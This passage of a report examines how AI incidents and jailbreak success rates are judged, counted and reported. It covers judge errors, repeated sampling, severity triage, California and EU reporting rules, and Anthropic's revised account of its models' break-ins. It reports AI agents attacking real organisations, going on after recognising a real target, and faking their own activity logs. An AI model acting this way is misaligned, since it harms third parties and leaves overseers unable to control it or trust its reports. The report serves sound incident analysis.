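| False alarms | 80 | 150 |
| Reported successes | 460 | 600 |
| Answers judged correctly | 800 | 800 |

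The judge's overall accuracy is 80% in both columns, so reporting it would not reveal the problem. The errors could even reverse a ranking. If attacks truly succeeded 60% of the time against A and 45% against B, the rates measured with the same judge would be 52% for A and 57% for B.

Judges make different errors on different systems. Wan and colleagues found this when two judges ranked the same pair of Llama models in opposite orders. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges, one based on GPT-4, often mistook a safe way of answering peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They also cite evidence that reported success rates fall as a model's answers get longer, possibly because judges make different mistakes on long answers.

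Attack methods can cause errors too. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, and the model may give a confused reply that the judge mistakes for compliance. A team that compared such an attack with a plainly worded one would then overestimate how much more effective the nonsense-character attack is.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. With those figures, the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers 50% for both A and B. However, doing this well takes a lot of hand labelling. If researchers checked the judge on 100 true successes and 100 true failures from each system, each corrected rate would still be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, and the difference between the two by about 13. That much labelling could be enough to show that the gap between A and B is false, but not to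 rank two systems that differ by five points.

### How many tries count as one attack

Even a judge that made no mistakes could produce a misleading comparison. An attack success rate usually counts a harmful request as a success if any attempt at it gets an answer, so the rate rises if the attacker gets more attempts per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, which scored 89% and 31%. The researchers who made the comparison collected 392 answers to each request for the first attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but collected only one answer to each request for the second. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries.

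To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. They used a setting that made the model's answers more random, but no attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the best attack may have added little.

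Some of those requests were also not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities and considered compliance a clear violation of OpenAI's policy for only one. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A judge that correctly recorded every case of compliance would therefore report many harmless "successes", which presumably make up part of the 83%.

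### Severity and category totals

A miscategorized case counts toward the wrong total even if nobody dismisses it. In 2021 Lalani and colleagues reported that people sending medical-device reports to the US regulator had filed some patients' deaths under categories other than death. Anyone who counted only the death category would have missed these deaths, which could be found only by reading the text of the reports.

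The most severe category is usually the smallest, which makes it the easiest to inflate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are critical, and reviewers underrate one in ten of those and wrongly call one in 50 of the others critical. They will report about 38 critical incidents, nearly twice the true number. Among the software flaws that both Claude and outside firms rated, Claude rated 60% more as critical than the firms did.

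Incident counts can be wrong even when triage errors run in both directions. In its pilot, MIT found that 43% of the models' errors on the EU risk level were too high and 57% too low. A split that even might leave the average rating roughly right but still distort the number of incidents at the highest level, since most incidents near that level's boundary may lie on the same side of it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under California law

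Severity labels can also determine whether a company must tell a government. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out of its restrictions. Where reporting laws exist, someone still has to decide whether an event meets the legal definition.

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to CounselStack's copy of the law. The definitions, which CounselStack also reproduces, cover four kinds of event:

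1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
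4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply inside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Mission Local reports that an official from California's emergency services office said at a state hearing on August 10, 2026, that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The first three definitions all require actual harm, and there is no sign that the intrusion injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion. Two careful reviewers should therefore agree that it meets none of those three. If they think such an intrusion should be reportable, they disagree with the law, and better triage would not change that.

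The fourth definition leaves more room for disagreement. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say the exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Mission Local summarises the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the text is narrower. Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement for materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, given the limited damage.

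They were also unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since public accounts in July didn't establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence arrived after the hearing. Mission Local reports, alongside METR's findings from late August, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A reviewer reopening the question now would have a stronger case for deception, though not necessarily for increased catastrophic risk. The official's answer could therefore have been reasonable on August 10 and still be worth reviewing.

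The category a reviewer chooses can change how much harm makes an incident reportable. If a model acts outside its developer's control and breaks one person's arm, the third definition applies. If the reviewer decides this wasn't a loss of control, the second definition requires more than 50 injuries. The definitions section doesn't define "loss of control". New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, so reviewers there face the same difficulty.

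### Three OpenAI incidents under EU law

OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed this on July 23, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. The EU defines serious incidents more broadly than California does. In draft guidance for a different group, high-risk AI systems, the Commission lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm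 to property or the environment. A summary of that guidance by the law firm Latham & Watkins gives no minimum number of injuries or dollar amount.

A count of mandatory reports in California would therefore leave out the Hugging Face intrusion, while a count of notifications in Brussels would include it, even if neither office made a mistake. OpenAI notified the Commission, but that doesn't prove it was required to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them.

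Comparing incidents under one law is a better way to look for inconsistent triage. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. For another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

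All three cases involve the same law and the same company, so differences between jurisdictions can't explain why OpenAI treated RubyGems differently. The incident may have been less severe, OpenAI's reviewers may have read an unclear rule in an unusual way, or they may have failed to apply it. Outsiders would need the company's written reasons for not filing to tell which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's second reading

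The same events can be labeled very differently, as Anthropic's two accounts of the three break-ins show. The table compares the July account, which treated the break-ins mainly as an operational failure, with the September account, which blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

| What happened | July reading | September reading |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was open to the internet | The main cause | Still necessary: isolation would have prevented the incidents |
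| Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation | It believed this, "arguably reasonably" | Its reasoning was biased, and clearer evidence of reality didn't meaningfully change its actions |
| An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real | A hopeful sign for newer models | Possibly luck, since the model carried on in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and kept attacking | It assumed the company was part of the exercise | It did assume that, but was reckless not to check |

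The third row matters most to anyone who relies on the record. The statement "The model stopped" was accurate in both months. In July, Anthropic cautiously interpreted it as consistent with better behavior in more advanced models, but a single run couldn't show how often that model would stop. Only rerunning the model from points partway through the incident showed that it usually didn't stop.

To test how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence, Anthropic also gave individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. This supports the finding of biased reasoning, since the evidence was apparently clear enough when the model had no task to finish.

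Other evidence for the new reading is weaker. Anthropic's examination of the models' internal activity only "weakly suggested" that their statements didn't match their internal state. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

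An incident can be both an operational failure and a case of misalignment. In these three cases, the open connection made the attacks possible, and the models' behaviour turned it into harm. A database that allows one cause per incident would have to move all three from operational failure to misalignment, and its chart would show three new alignment failures although nothing new had happened. Two separate cause fields would avoid this.

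Recording observations separately from explanations would also help. Mythos 5 wrote about a simulation, but the explanation that it believed in one has not held up. Anthropic's July post said that it reflected the company's current understanding, and a month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that a deeper analysis was under way. A reader who copied only the July label would have missed both warnings.

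Copies of an incident report can keep a label after the original author has dropped it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated September 1, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments and describes three organisations and a period from April to July. The entry matches the July announcement and was a fair summary when it appeared. Anthropic has since changed its explanation and added a fourth incident from January, so anyone who uses the entry to count incidents, date the first one or classify the cause will get an outdated answer.

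### When the labelling model changes

Replacing an automated reviewer can create a false trend across a whole database. MIT's tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4 to classify reports in June 2026, when MIT announced that it would switch to a better model, revise the instructions, and reclassify every report. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine had already used the tracker's results.

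Reclassifying everything is the right choice for studying trends, because the same model and rules then apply to every year. If MIT used the new model only for new reports, any jump at the changeover could come from the model. But reclassifying everything changes past figures that people have already quoted. If MIT didn't keep the old labels, nobody could tell whether a quoted figure was wrong or came from an earlier version.

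Some labels would change without a new model, since even the most consistent model in MIT's pilot didn't always repeat its answers. A team should run the old model twice before attributing all the differences to the new one.

A team that can't relabel its whole archive can have both models label the same sample of reports. It should then estimate each model's sensitivity and specificity and correct both series, or publish them as separate lines with a gap between them, rather than multiply the old counts by a single conversion factor. The right factor depends on the share of reports that are serious. In the example with 10,000 reports, 2% of them serious, the earlier model flagged 434 and the more specific later model flagged 238, a ratio of 0.55. If 4% were serious, they would flag 568 and 376, a ratio of 0.66.

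Changes in how people search for reports can also make incident counts from different years hard to compare. The AI Incident Database (2026), for example, went back through the Balkan press for incidents it had missed. Its roundup for May to July dates incidents by when they happened, not when an editor added them, so the count for a past year can keep rising, and the latest year will look low until editors have added the incidents still missing.

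New laws also change official incident counts. Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted their own requirements. OpenAI has called for California's law to be stronger. If legislators lower the reporting threshold, reports will probably increase even if AI systems behave exactly as before. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends adding near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These additions seem sensible, but anyone comparing years would have to count the old and new categories separately.

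### What a record should carry

Current reporting rules mostly cover the event. Arnold and Llerena say that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report much more, including a timeline, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Regular updates make it easier to correct an initial assessment, but readers also need to know how the company chose each label.

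For the invented gas leak that Ruth and Imran reviewed, the company's record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original labels, March 9 | Ruth: near miss, high severity, escalate. Imran: software fault, low severity, file a bug |
| Reasons | Ruth rated the possible explosion. Imran rated the repaired pipe |
| Rules used | Version 3, with one severity rating |
| Reviewers | Two people who didn't see each other's labels; no AI model |
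| First decision | Escalate. A third reviewer read both sets of reasons |
| Revised label, April 2 | No actual harm, critical potential harm |
| Reason for the revision | Version 4 of the rules rates the two separately. The logs also showed that the agent had read the word "gas" |
| Duty to report | The laws checked, their versions, and the condition that the case met or failed |

If an AI model had been a reviewer, the entry would need to record its exact version, its instructions and the material it saw. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. Without the logs, the company couldn't have justified the revision in April, and nobody could check it later.

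The rule version is important here because the rules and the evidence changed at the same time. The new rules would have separated actual from potential harm whatever the logs contained. Without the rule version, a reader might think that the company raised the severity from low or high to critical because of the logs.

Agreement and estimated misses describe a batch of reports, so they belong beside the published total. For the 10,000 reports in the first year of the example, the company could publish this:

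The reviewer flagged 434 of 10,000 reports under version 3 of the rules. A second person reread all 434 and confirmed 140 as serious. In a test, the reviewer caught 70 of 100 known serious cases. That rate suggests that about 200 of the 10,000 reports were serious and the reviewer missed about 60. The test cases may have been easier than real ones, so the number missed could be higher. Two reviewers also independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 reports. They both flagged 18 of the same reports as serious, and each flagged 25 that the other did not.
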